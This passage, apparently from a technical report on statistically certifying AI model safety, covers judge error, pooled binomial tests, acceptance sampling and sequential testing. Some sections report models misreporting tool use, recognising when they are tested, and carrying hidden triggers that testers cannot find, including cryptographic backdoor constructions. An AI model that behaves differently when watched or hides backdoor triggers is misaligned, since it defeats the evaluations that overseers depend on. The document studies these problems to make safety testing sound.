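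The developer rarely knows the two error rates exactly, and they may differ between models. Cartagena and Teixeira included legitimate requests to check how often their automatic rules raised false alarms. The rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, which tended to make unnecessary tool calls. The rate also rose from 1.8% to 7.7% when the system prompt encouraged tool use. A correction based on the average of 3.8% would be wrong for both models.

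Changing the judge can move a score across the bar too. The 83.1% refusal rate in Larsen's study came from using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, and the rate for the same model was 79.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses that both labelled, with a kappa of 0.62, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither judge's labels are known to be correct, so the disagreement shows that at least one judge is often wrong but not which one.

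Even a perfectly accurate scorer can measure something other than what readers assume. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% pass rate in the tool tests, mostly because it didn't use tools. Under the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of interactions. Among interactions with at least one tool call, all six models passed only 11% to 24% of the time. If real users make a model use its tools more often, its pass rate could fall sharply even if its judgement stays the same.

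### A test population unlike real use

If a developer's prompts differ from what users send, more batches give a more precise answer to the wrong question.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to sample directly from real use. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the older model's reply and has the new model answer instead. An AI grader checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool, and the company uses the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. It can check the forecast by applying the same grader to real conversations with the released model.

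Over about 1.3 million conversations and several versions of GPT-5, the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least that factor after release, the forecasts predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts.

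The simulation did less well against the much simpler forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories but not on average, so the data didn't support the preregistered hypothesis that it would be better. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially. Those 11 categories matter most for a release decision, but the developer learns which they are only after the release.

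The largest error was in the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could remove much of the error.

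Errors of this kind don't shrink as the sample grows. If a forecast puts the failure rate at 4%, an error of the median size could mean that the real rate is 6%, so only 94% of responses are safe and the model misses the 95% bar. A confidence interval based on a million simulated replies would be very narrow and could still exclude the true rate. To allow for an error of the median size, the developer would have to require a forecast failure rate of at most 3.3%, and half of the errors are larger than the median.

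The method also simulates only one reply per conversation, and the main study left out business customers, users of OpenAI's API and conversations with attached files. Users may behave differently once a more capable model arrives. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages and treats it as a supplement to adversarial testing.

Outside testers don't have access to these conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. Old public conversations therefore provide some evidence about current use, but not enough to settle a close decision about a threshold.

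### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In the OpenAI study, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read records of the model's work and classified each as coming from a test or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

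In tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, GPT-5.2's written reasoning explicitly mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. Recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model behaves better during it, but the monitor also flagged this awareness as affecting the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated deployment. If a model is safe 99.9% of the time in tests and 90% of the time in use, ten batches will nearly always pass, and each added batch will make the result look stronger.

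Srivastava proves how badly outside testing can fail in such cases. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input has some feature, called a trigger, that appears in a share ε of test prompts but a larger share δ of real ones. No deception is required. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested where snow is rare and then sold to someone who lives where it snows all the time. If L is the increase in the failure rate when the trigger is present, then for any way of estimating the real failure rate from m random test prompts, there is a model for which the average error is at least

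(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

In the earlier example, one test prompt in 10,000 contained a phrase that switched off the refusals of an otherwise perfect model, and a test of 200 prompts usually missed it. If one in ten real prompts contains that phrase, the real pass rate is 90%. With 200 test prompts, the guaranteed error is about 2.5 percentage points, half the distance between the bar and a 100% pass rate. Increasing the sample to 10,000 prompts lowers it to 0.9 points.

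Letting testers choose their own prompts, even in response to earlier answers, doesn't remove the problem if the triggers are scattered unpredictably. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, Srivastava also constructs models whose triggers are easy to activate with a secret key but practically impossible to find without it. These are worst cases, built to defeat testers, and they don't show how common such models are. But because such models are possible, a developer who wants to rule out hidden triggers needs evidence beyond test results, such as inspection of the model's internals, limits on how it is built or monitoring after release.

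Certifying that a rule has no exceptions is harder still. Wu and colleagues study Boolean circuits, which turn a string of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. A circuit with n inputs has 2ⁿ possible input strings, and telling a perfect circuit from one that gets M of them wrong can take on the order of 2ⁿ/M queries. For 30 inputs and 1,000 wrong answers, that is about a million queries. The limit can hold even when the tester makes more queries than there are bits in the circuit's full description, so a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to certify by querying it.

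## Pooling the batches into one test

The developer in the running example has 200 scored responses and can test the claim on all of them at once. The pooled test ignores the batch boundaries and counts the unsafe responses. It certifies the model only if a model exactly at the 95% threshold would rarely produce so few unsafe responses.

### At most four unsafe responses in 200

The binomial formula gives a model exactly at the safety threshold a 2.6% chance of producing four or fewer unsafe responses in 200, and a 6.2% chance of producing five or fewer. A developer who allows at most a 5% chance of false certification can therefore accept no more than four unsafe responses.

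The valid version of the counting rule requires all ten batches to pass. The table compares it with the pooled test on the same 200 responses, and with a smaller pooled test that uses 124 responses and allows two unsafe ones.

| True pass rate | All ten batches pass (200 prompts) | At most 4 unsafe in 200 | At most 2 unsafe in 124 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 95% (the bar) | 4.7% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
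| 97% | 27.9% | 28.1% | 27.8% |
| 98% | 53.9% | 62.9% | 54.8% |
| 99% | 84.4% | 94.8% | 87.2% |

The pooled test on 200 responses is less likely than the batch count to certify a model at the threshold and more likely to certify a good one. A 99% model fails the pooled test about 5% of the time and the batch count about 16% of the time. The smaller pooled test, on 124 responses, performs almost the same as the batch count does on 200.

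Pooling also gives a more useful number to publish. With four unsafe responses in 200, the exact 95% lower bound on the true pass rate is 95.5%, and with none it is 98.5%. A reader who knows only that all ten batches passed can put the lower bound no higher than 95.1%.

### Why the total is the best statistic

The total is a sufficient statistic when the responses are independent and identically distributed. In 1933, Neyman and Pearson showed how to use it to choose between two specific rates. Among all tests with a given error rate, the most powerful one certifies when the data are sufficiently more likely under the good rate than under the bad one.

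For rates of 99% and 95%, the ratio of the two likelihoods after d unsafe responses in 200 is

(0.99/0.95)²⁰⁰⁻ᵈ · (0.01/0.05)ᵈ.

With no unsafe responses, the data are about 3,800 times as likely under the 99% model as under the other. Each unsafe response divides that ratio by 5.2, whichever batch it is in, so the ratio is 5.2 after four and almost exactly 1 after five. Because every unsafe response lowers the ratio, the most powerful test sets a maximum number of unsafe responses across all the batches.

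The batch count does not follow this ordering. If the only two unsafe responses fall in the same batch, the all-ten rule rejects the model, even though the results are 141 times as likely from the 99% model as from the 95% model. The rule certifies a model with exactly one unsafe response in every batch, a result about 3,900 times as likely from the 95% model.

Karlin and Rubin extended the result in 1956 to cases in which the good rate isn't known. Each unsafe response lowers the likelihood ratio whatever the good rate is, and the cut-off depends only on the error rate at the bar. The same test is therefore the most powerful against 96%, 98% and every other rate above the bar.

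This guarantee compares tests with equal error rates. At 97% the batch count nearly matches the pooled test only because it falsely certifies more often at the bar. If the developer also certified a random 56% of cases with exactly five unsafe responses, the pooled test would have the same false certification rate at the bar, 4.7%. It would then certify a 97% model 37% of the time, against 28% for the batch count, and a 98% model 72% of the time, against 54%. Nobody should decide a release at random, but the calculation shows how much statistical power is lost by counting batches instead of pooling them.

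The proof fails if responses within a batch are correlated. The total is then no longer a sufficient statistic, and the pooled test's false certification rate can exceed 5%, as the design-effect calculations showed. The developer can check for correlation using the batch scores. Suppose 196 responses are safe and all four unsafe ones are in the same batch. The pooled test certifies the model, but four independent failures would all fall in one batch only about once in 1,300 times, so the developer should examine that batch before publishing the result.

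Differences between prompts are less of a threat to the error rate. If each prompt is a new random draw from the whole population, the number of unsafe responses is exactly binomial, however much the prompts vary. If the developer instead fixes the number of prompts from each domain in proportion to its share of the population, the test becomes stricter. Hoeffding proved in 1956 that when the cut-off is this far below the expected number of failures, unequal failure rates can only reduce the chance of staying within it. A model that never fails in nine equally common domains and fails half the time in the tenth is safe 95% of the time on average. With 20 prompts per domain, it passes the pooled test 0.6% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the same number of randomly drawn prompts. The pooled test remains valid for the average in such cases, but the safety claim may not be about the average.

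### Designing a test from two risks

Before collecting data, a developer can choose both the number of prompts and the cut-off. Dodge and Romig (1929) solved this problem for factory inspection in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*. They wanted to protect the buyer of a lot from defective goods at the lowest inspection cost.

The designer picks two quality levels and a risk for each. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot at a level that the buyer considers unacceptable. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a lot at a level that should pass. For a safety test, the consumer's risk is false certification at the bar, and the producer's risk is missed certification at some better rate, p1. NIST gives one binomial equation for each risk and notes that the pair has no direct solution, so a computer has to search for the sample size and cut-off. In practice, the developer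 looks for the smallest sample size for which some cut-off d satisfies both conditions:

P(at most d unsafe, given p0) ≤ 5% and P(at most d unsafe, given p1) ≥ 90%.

The table lists the smallest sample that satisfies the first condition at the 95% bar for each number of unsafe responses allowed.

| Unsafe responses allowed | Prompts needed | Chance of certifying a 98% model | Chance of certifying a 99% model |
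|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 63% | 93% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% | 96% |

The smallest plan that certifies a 99% model at least 90% of the time uses 153 prompts and allows three unsafe responses. For the same chance of certifying a 98% model, the smallest plan uses 311 prompts and allows nine. A 97% model requires about 830 prompts, and a 96% model about 3,700. Halving the gap between the model's safety rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

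A round number of prompts can be a bad choice. A test of 200 prompts allows four unsafe responses, the same as a test of 181, so the 19 extra prompts only make a good model more likely to fail. A model that responds safely 98% of the time has a 63% chance of passing with 200 prompts and a 70% chance with 181. A test of 208 prompts allows five unsafe responses, which raises the chance to 76%.

Published inspection tables make the calculation unnecessary, but their conventions differ from those of a safety test. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) covers lots that a buyer judges in isolation. For a limiting quality of 5% defective and a lot of 3,201 to 10,000 items, it prescribes a sample of 200 and accepts the lot if the sample has at most five defects. In a model test, that plan would have a false certification rate of 6.2%, which meets ISO's target of about 10%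 for the consumer's risk but exceeds a promised limit of 5%.

Tables indexed by acceptance quality limit (AQL) would be a worse choice. ISO (2026) intends them to make rejected lots costly enough that suppliers keep their average quality at least as good as the AQL. They aren't designed to prove that one lot is better than the AQL, and a lot exactly at that level usually passes. One plan in *Attribute Sampling Plans*, for an AQL of 5%, samples 51 items and allows five defects. If 5% of the goods are defective, it accepts them 96% of the time. A developer who entered a 95% safety bar as an AQL of 5% would get a test even more lenient than requiring six batches out of ten to pass. The bar should instead be entered as the limiting quality, the level that should almost never pass.

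The names of the errors can also be confusing. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* calls rejecting a good lot a Type I error, because factory inspectors start by assuming the lot is good. A safety tester starts by assuming the model is bad, so the Type I error is certifying a bad model.

### A lot or a process

An inspector may want to judge a particular lot or the machine that made it. A lot is finite, so each item inspected leaves fewer unknown. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a plan that samples 134 items from a lot of 1,000 and accepts the lot if at most three are defective. Under the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for drawing without replacement, a lot with 5% defective items passes 7.8% of the time. If the 134 items came instead from a machine running endlessly with a 5% defect rate, the binomial distribution would apply and the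 chance of passing would be 9.3%. An inspector who checked all 1,000 items would know the lot's quality exactly, but would still have only a sample of the machine's output.

A model evaluation usually resembles the test of a process, because users keep sending new prompts and the claim covers responses the model has yet to produce. The binomial distribution therefore applies, however large the test is compared with the developer's prompt collection. The exception is a claim about a fixed benchmark on which the model always gives the same answers. A developer who ran 200 of the benchmark's 1,000 questions would be sampling from a finite lot.

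When a lot fails, a factory inspector can also check every remaining item and replace the defective ones. NIST calculates that, with its 52-item plan and lots of 10,000, the average defect rate after inspection is at most 3.7%, which occurs when 6% of incoming items are defective. A model developer can't check a model's future responses in advance. The closest equivalent is a filter that checks every response during use, and the developer would have to test the model and filter together.

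NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* stresses that a sampling plan is for deciding about a lot, not for estimating its quality. A shipment that passes goes to the customer whether or not anyone estimates its quality, but a model's certificate may stay in use for months and influence later decisions, which is a good reason to publish the lower bound along with the verdict.

### A minimum for each domain

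Combining lots reduces inspection but weakens the claim about each one. In an ISO example, a furniture maker buys 5,000 packs of screws and sets a limiting quality of 3.15% incorrect packs. If the order is treated as four lots of 1,250, the buyer inspects 125 packs from each and accepts a lot with at most one incorrect pack in the sample. Treating the order as a single lot requires only one sample of 200, with at most three incorrect packs allowed. This cuts inspection from 500 packs to 200, and the supplier can have more than twice the defect rate (0.70% instead of 0.31%) and still have a 95% chance of passing. However, the buyer loses the separate check on each group of 1,250, and the consumer's risk rises from 8.6% to 12.0%.

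A developer can keep both kinds of protection by pooling all the results to test the average and also testing a minimum in each domain. For example, the developer might claim that the model averages at least 95% and scores at least 90% in each of ten domains. Since every test must pass, the developer can use the full 5% error allowance for each one, as in any intersection-union test.

The minimum determines how large the test must be. The table gives the smallest test, covering ten equally common domains, that a model with a 99% pass rate in every domain passes at least 90% of the time.

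| Minimum in each domain | Prompts per domain | Unsafe responses allowed per domain | Total prompts | Chance of certifying a 99% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no fixed number | no limit | 153 | 93% |
| 80% | 30 | 2 | 300 | 97% |
| 85% | 40 | 2 | 400 | 93% |
| 90% | 76 | 3 | 760 | 93% |
| 95% | 234 | 6 | 2,340 | 91% |

Once the developer has run the domain tests, testing the average takes almost no extra work. With 760 results, the test allows up to 27 unsafe responses, and a model that responds safely 99% of the time would give about eight.

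A test of the average nearly always certifies the earlier model, which scores 99% in nine domains and 80% in one. Requiring at least 90% safe responses in every domain would stop it. If the test uses 76 prompts in the weak domain and allows at most three unsafe responses, the model passes about once in 18,000 attempts.

The minimums can differ between domains. A developer could require 95% in the two domains where failures do the most harm and 85% in the other eight. That takes 788 prompts, about a third as many as requiring 95% everywhere, and a 99% model still passes 92% of the time.

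ISO tells inspectors to sample each part of a mixed lot in proportion to its size, which keeps the total a fair measure of the average. But a proportional sample can contain too few prompts from a rare domain to test any useful minimum. If only 1% of requests concern self-harm, for example, a sample of 760 contains about eight of them. The developer can draw extra self-harm prompts for the domain test only, as long as it decides before testing which prompts count towards the average.

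In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply the same logic to attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can choose among many settings, such as the number of steps the attack takes, and the classifier counts as safe only if its failure rate is below the limit for all of them. They calculate a p-value for each setting and prove that the largest is a valid p-value for the claim as a whole. Running every setting would take a lot of computation, so they use a search algorithm to look for the worst one. Similarly, when a model must meet a minimum in each of ten domains, the overall p-value is the largest of the ten domain p-values.

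### Combining p-values

A developer might instead calculate a p-value for each batch and combine the ten. R. A. Fisher's method uses the sum

F = −2 · Σ ln(pᵢ), for i from 1 to m.

If the model is at the bar and each p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, and a large F is evidence that the model exceeds the bar. Stouffer's method converts each p-value into a score zᵢ, the point on the standard normal curve with an area of pᵢ to its right. It then calculates

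Z = Σ zᵢ / √m,

which follows the standard normal distribution under the same conditions.

Both methods work poorly for small batches. The best possible batch, with 20 safe responses out of 20, has a p-value of 0.358. If all ten batches are perfect, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.43 and Stouffer's gives 0.13, so neither would certify a model with 200 safe responses out of 200. Pooling the responses gives a p-value of 0.95²⁰⁰, or 0.000035. The two methods give much higher values because they assume that one batch in twenty will have a p-value below 0.05, which is impossible with only 20 responses. A developer could replace the standard distributions with exact ones for batches of 20, but the data needed to do that would also be enough to pool the responses.

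Larger batches largely solve this problem, but the combined p-value can still be low when the overall pass rate is below the bar. Suppose a developer tests two equally common domains with 200 prompts each and finds no unsafe responses in one and 40 in the other. The overall pass rate is 90%, well below the bar. Fisher's method still gives a p-value of 0.0004, because the second domain's p-value is almost 1 and its logarithm adds almost nothing to the sum. This is valid evidence that the model exceeds the bar in at least one domain, but it is useless for certifying the average. Stouffer's method gives a p-value above 0.99, because the bad domain's result outweighs the good one's.

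Combining p-values is most useful when the results can't be added into one total. One laboratory may report a pass rate and another an average severity score, or outside readers may have only the published p-values. Stouffer's method can then combine the p-values into one, as long as the tests are independent and address the same claim.

### The Bayesian version

The pooled test limits how often bad models pass. Finding the probability that this particular model meets the bar requires a Bayesian analysis, for which the developer must state a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p was before the test. A beta distribution with parameters a and b is a convenient prior because the response counts are added to its parameters. After s safe and f unsafe responses, the posterior distribution is a beta distribution with parameters a + s and b + f. The prior therefore acts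 like a + b earlier responses, of which a were safe.

The uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After 196 safe responses out of 200, it gives a 97.4% probability that p is above 95%. That is close to one minus the pooled p-value of 0.026, so the two methods lead to similar decisions here, although their numbers mean different things.

Other priors lead to different decisions. The table assumes that the developer certifies the model when the posterior probability that it exceeds the bar is at least 95%.

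| Prior, as earlier responses | Probability above the bar before testing | After 196 of 200 safe | Unsafe responses allowed in 200 | False certification at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 of 100 safe | 23% | 88.5% | 2 | 0.2% |
| Uniform | 5% | 97.4% | 4 | 2.6% |
| 99 of 100 safe | 99.4% | 99.9% | 8 | 33% |

With the last prior, the developer is sure enough to certify the model before running any prompts, and a model at the bar would pass the test a third of the time. The prior based on 93 safe responses out of 100 is the strictest, although it gives the model a better initial chance of meeting the bar than the uniform prior does. It puts its weight just below the bar, where bad models are hardest to detect, while the uniform prior spreads most of its weight over pass rates such as 30% or 60%, which 200 prompts easily rule out.

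A regulator who receives a Bayesian certificate can therefore ask for the last column of the table. The developer can calculate it for any prior by finding the largest number of unsafe responses that still allows certification, then applying the binomial formula.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor could base a defensible prior on the fraction of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that proved safe after long use.

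When a test turns up failures, the conservative method also requires the assessor to assume a lower limit on the model's failure rate. Suppose, as before, that the assessor starts with 80% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. Four unsafe responses in 200 are unlikely if the model almost never fails, so the most pessimistic prior puts that 80% on the lowest rate allowed. If the lower limit is 0.5%, the probability that the model meets the bar is at least 78% after the test. If the limit is 0.1%, the guaranteed minimum falls to 1%. The pooled test certifies the model on the same 200 responses without assuming a lower limit or any initial confidence.

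## Testing batch by batch with a valid stopping rule

The 200-prompt pooled test runs to the end even when the first few batches leave little doubt about the result. A sequential test lets the developer check the results after every batch, or even every response, and stop as soon as they are clear enough. Repeated checks inflate the error rate unless the stopping rule accounts for them.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

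Abraham Wald developed the best-known sequential test in the 1940s for industrial quality control. The developer starts with two specific hypotheses about the true pass rate, here 95% (the bar) and 99%. It also picks two error rates, here 5% for falsely certifying a 95% model and 10% for failing to certify a 99% model. After each response, it updates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the results so far are at 99% than at 95%. Taking logarithms turns this into a running total:

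- a safe response adds ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.0412
- an unsafe response adds ln(0.01/0.05) = −1.609.

The developer certifies the model if the total reaches ln[(1 − 0.10)/0.05] = 2.89. It stops without certifying if the total falls to ln[0.10/(1 − 0.05)] = −2.25. It keeps testing while the total is between those boundaries.

A model with no unsafe responses reaches the upper boundary after 71 trials. Each unsafe response costs about 39 further safe ones. Suppose that only the second batch contains an unsafe response:

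| Batch | Safe responses out of 20 | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | +0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 19 | −0.83 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 20 | +0.82 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 20 | +0.82 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 20 | +0.82 | 2.47 |
| 6 | 20 | +0.82 | 3.30 |

The total crosses 2.89 at the 111th response, partway through the sixth batch, and the developer certifies the model.

The order of the results can affect when the test ends. If the first batch has two unsafe responses, the total is −2.48 and the test ends. If a perfect batch comes first and the batch with two unsafe responses comes second, the total is −1.65 and the test continues.

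The next table compares this test with the smallest fixed-size plan for the same two error rates. That plan uses 153 prompts and allows three unsafe responses. The figures are exact and assume that the developer checks after every response.

| True pass rate | Sequential test certifies | Average number of responses | Fixed test of 153 certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (the bar) | 5.0% | 62 | 4.9% |
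| 97% | 33% | 112 | 32% |
| 99% | 94% | 105 | 93% |

The two tests certify almost equally often, but the sequential test uses about 31% fewer responses for a 99% model and 60% fewer for a model at the bar. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi similarly report that when a dangerous capability is absent, their version of Wald's test uses up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees.

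Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or lower error rates has a smaller average sample size at either of the two hypotheses. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that the proof applies to a test whose boundaries give exactly the intended error rates, and that those boundaries are hard to calculate. Wald's formulas assume that the total lands exactly on a boundary, but in practice it jumps past. The formulas guarantee only that the false certification rate is at most 0.05/0.90, or 5.6%, and the missed certification rate at most 0.10/0.95, or 10.5%. In this example the actual rates are 5.03% and 6.0%, so the rate of false certification, the more serious error, is slightly above the intended 5%.

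A developer who has promised a false certification rate of at most 5% should raise the upper boundary to ln(1/0.05) = 3.00 and reduce the lower boundary to ln(0.10) = −2.30. A perfect run then takes 73 responses instead of 71, and the false certification rate falls to 4.6%. Fischer and Ramdas also show how to recover part of the loss by increasing each step's evidence as far as possible without letting the total overshoot the upper boundary.

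If the developer checks only after complete batches of 20, both pairs of boundaries give the same rule. It depends only on the number of unsafe responses so far:

| Batches completed | Certify if unsafe responses total | Stop without certifying at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not yet possible | 2 |
| 2 or 3 | not yet possible | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | not possible | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | not possible | 5 |
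| 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | not possible | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | end of test |

With the limit of ten batches, this rule certifies a model at the bar 3.3% of the time and a 99% model 88% of the time. It uses 115 responses on average for the 99% model. Both its error rates are lower than the all-ten counting rule's, and it uses fewer responses. The pooled test on 200 responses certifies a 99% model more often, 95% of the time.

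### A few planned looks

Clinical trials usually check their results only a few times, because each check means assembling and reviewing patient data. A group sequential design divides the allowed error rate among these planned checks. Pocock's 1977 version uses the same critical value at every check. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 version makes it very hard to stop early, which leaves the final check almost as lenient as a test with no early checks. For five equally spaced checks and a one-sided 5% error rate, Pocock's version requires a p-value below about 1.7% each time, while O'Brien and Fleming's requires one below 0.01% at the first check and 4.0% at the last.

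Lan and DeMets generalised these designs in 1983 with error spending. The tester chooses a function that says how much of the 5% may be used up by the time a given share of the data is in. The looks can then come at irregular times, provided that their timing doesn't depend on the results. With two looks, at 100 and 200 responses, a developer could spend most of the error early or most of it late:

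| Plan | Unsafe responses allowed at 100 | Allowed at 200 | False certification at the bar | Certifies a 99% model | Average responses for a 99% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly early | 1 | 3 | 4.1% | 89% | 126 |
| Mostly late | 0 | 4 | 3.0% | 95% | 163 |

The second plan is the ordinary 200-response test, except that it stops early and certifies the model if the first 100 responses all pass. Stopping early raises the false certification rate only from 2.6% to 3.0%, and it saves an average of 37 responses when the model's true pass rate is 99%. The first plan saves twice as many responses but certifies fewer good models.

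Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, apply Pocock's approach to AI evaluation. They add 100 examples at a time and can stop for several reasons, such as when the score is clearly above or below a threshold, or when a useful result has become unlikely. On a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, stopping once the confidence interval was within 2.5 points either side of the score cut testing by 80%. Most of that reduction comes from accepting a less precise answer, and a margin of 2.5 points is too wide to show whether a model scoring 96% meets a 95% threshold.

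The method also assumes that results are independent, that the test statistic is roughly normally distributed, and that the developer decides beforehand how many times to check the results. Because the normal approximation is inaccurate for pass rates near 100%, developers should calculate the limits for a safety test from the binomial distribution, as in the table.

### Why a test can stop at any time

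Some tests stay valid without any schedule of looks. The reason is easiest to see as a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the model is better than the bar. Each safe response multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, and each unsafe response multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The gambler's money is then Wald's likelihood ratio. If the model is exactly at the bar, the average multiplier is

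0.95 · (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 · (0.01/0.05) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1,

so the game is fair. If the model is below the bar, the average multiplier is less than 1 and the gambler tends to lose.

Suppose many gamblers each start with $1, play separately against models at the safety threshold, and quit on reaching $20. No gambler can have less than nothing, so if more than 5% of them reached $20, the average across all gamblers would exceed 0.05 · $20 = $1. But the average in a fair game stays at $1, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. In 1939, Jean Ville proved the general result that when the null hypothesis is true, the chance that such a process ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

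The guarantee covers every possible stopping time at once, so the developer can check the results at any time, stop because the money ran out, or add batches it hadn't planned. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys the methods that rest on this argument. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-process updates this measure as batches arrive and keeps the same property whenever the developer stops. The developer can also use 1 divided by the highest value so far as a p-value, as *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) discusses. If the evidence peaks at 12.5 and then declines, the developer can still report a p-value of 1/12.5, or 0.08.

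The developer multiplies the e-values of successive batches. A batch of 20 safe responses has an e-value of 1.042²⁰ = 2.28, a batch with one unsafe response has 0.44, and a batch with two has 0.08. Four perfect batches give 2.28⁴ = 27, which is above 20, so the developer can certify. The six batches in the earlier example also give 2.28⁵ · 0.44 = 27. Unlike a count of passing batches, the product takes into account how many responses in each batch were unsafe.

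Multiplying the batches' e-values is valid if each e-value averages at most 1 for a model at or below the bar, whatever happened in earlier batches. The developer may therefore choose the size of the next batch after seeing the previous one's results. But correlated responses violate this condition. In the extreme case, where all 20 responses in a batch are always alike, the e-value for a model at the bar averages 2.2, and the guarantee no longer holds.

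A developer who sets the upper boundary at 20 can ignore Wald's lower boundary and keep testing without exceeding the 5% limit. Doing the same with Wald's original upper boundary of 18 would weaken the guarantee to 1 in 18, or 5.6%.

### Choosing what to bet on

The gambler's multipliers depend on the alternative, which has been 99% so far. If the developer picks 97% instead, an unsafe response reduces the evidence less, but a perfect run needs 144 responses instead of 73 to reach 20. If the developer picks 100%, a perfect run needs only 59, but a single unsafe response permanently reduces the evidence to zero. This test is the same as the shortest fixed-size test, which uses 59 prompts and allows no failures.

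A poorly chosen alternative can make certification unlikely however long the test runs. If the alternative is 99%, the evidence shrinks on average for any model below about 97.5%, including models at 96% or 97% that meet the bar.

Ramdas and colleagues describe two remedies. The developer can split the initial stake among several alternatives and add up the results. A developer who puts half on 97% and half on 99% can certify a perfect run after 86 responses, and is sure to certify a 97% model eventually. Or the developer can estimate the pass rate from the earlier batches and use that as the alternative for the next batch. After a perfect batch the raw estimate is 100%, and Ramdas and colleagues call acting on it "betting the farm", so the developer should first lower the estimate slightly.

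Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, start from a fixed-size test. After each response, they calculate the chance that the full test would end in a pass, given the results so far and assuming the null hypothesis is true. For the 200-response pooled test and a model at the bar, this chance starts at 2.6% and on average neither rises nor falls. By Ville's inequality, it reaches 53% at most 0.026/0.53 ≈ 5% of the time, so the developer can certify the model as soon as that happens. A model with no unsafe responses reaches 53% after 110 responses. A model that would have passed the full test still passes, because the chance is 100% by the end. The method therefore keeps the full power of the 200-response test, and allows early stopping by raising the limit on false certification from 2.6% to 5%.

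### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each response. The stated probability is the chance that all of them contain the true pass rate, so the developer can stop at any point and report the latest interval. To construct the sequence, the developer runs a separate bet against every possible pass rate and keeps the pass rates whose bets have not reached 20.

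The freedom to stop at any point makes the intervals wider. If the bets are spread evenly over all alternative safe-response rates from 0 to 100%, the 95% interval after 196 safe responses out of 200 starts at 92.1%. The ordinary two-sided exact interval, which is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, starts at 95.0%.

The construction matters even more for pass rates near 100%. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples a model's answers repeatedly and stops once the failure rate is clearly below or above a limit. Its margin of error after n answers is

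r = √[ ln(2 · log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) ],

where δ is the error allowance. With δ at 5%, a model needs 1,222 safe responses in a row before the margin shrinks to five percentage points, whereas the likelihood ratio certifies it after 73. The formula has to cover failure rates near 50%, where results vary most, and makes no use of the much smaller variation near 0%. (For rates close to 50%, the margin in fact shrinks slightly too fast to hold over an unlimited run. For rates near 5% it is far wider than necessary.)

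### Choosing prompts from earlier results

A sequential tester can also use earlier results to decide what to test next. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups a benchmark's questions so that the model's scores vary little within each group. Its algorithm draws the next question from the group that contributes most to the overall uncertainty, updates the groups, and stops when the margin of error is small enough. The margin is calculated to account for this repeated checking.

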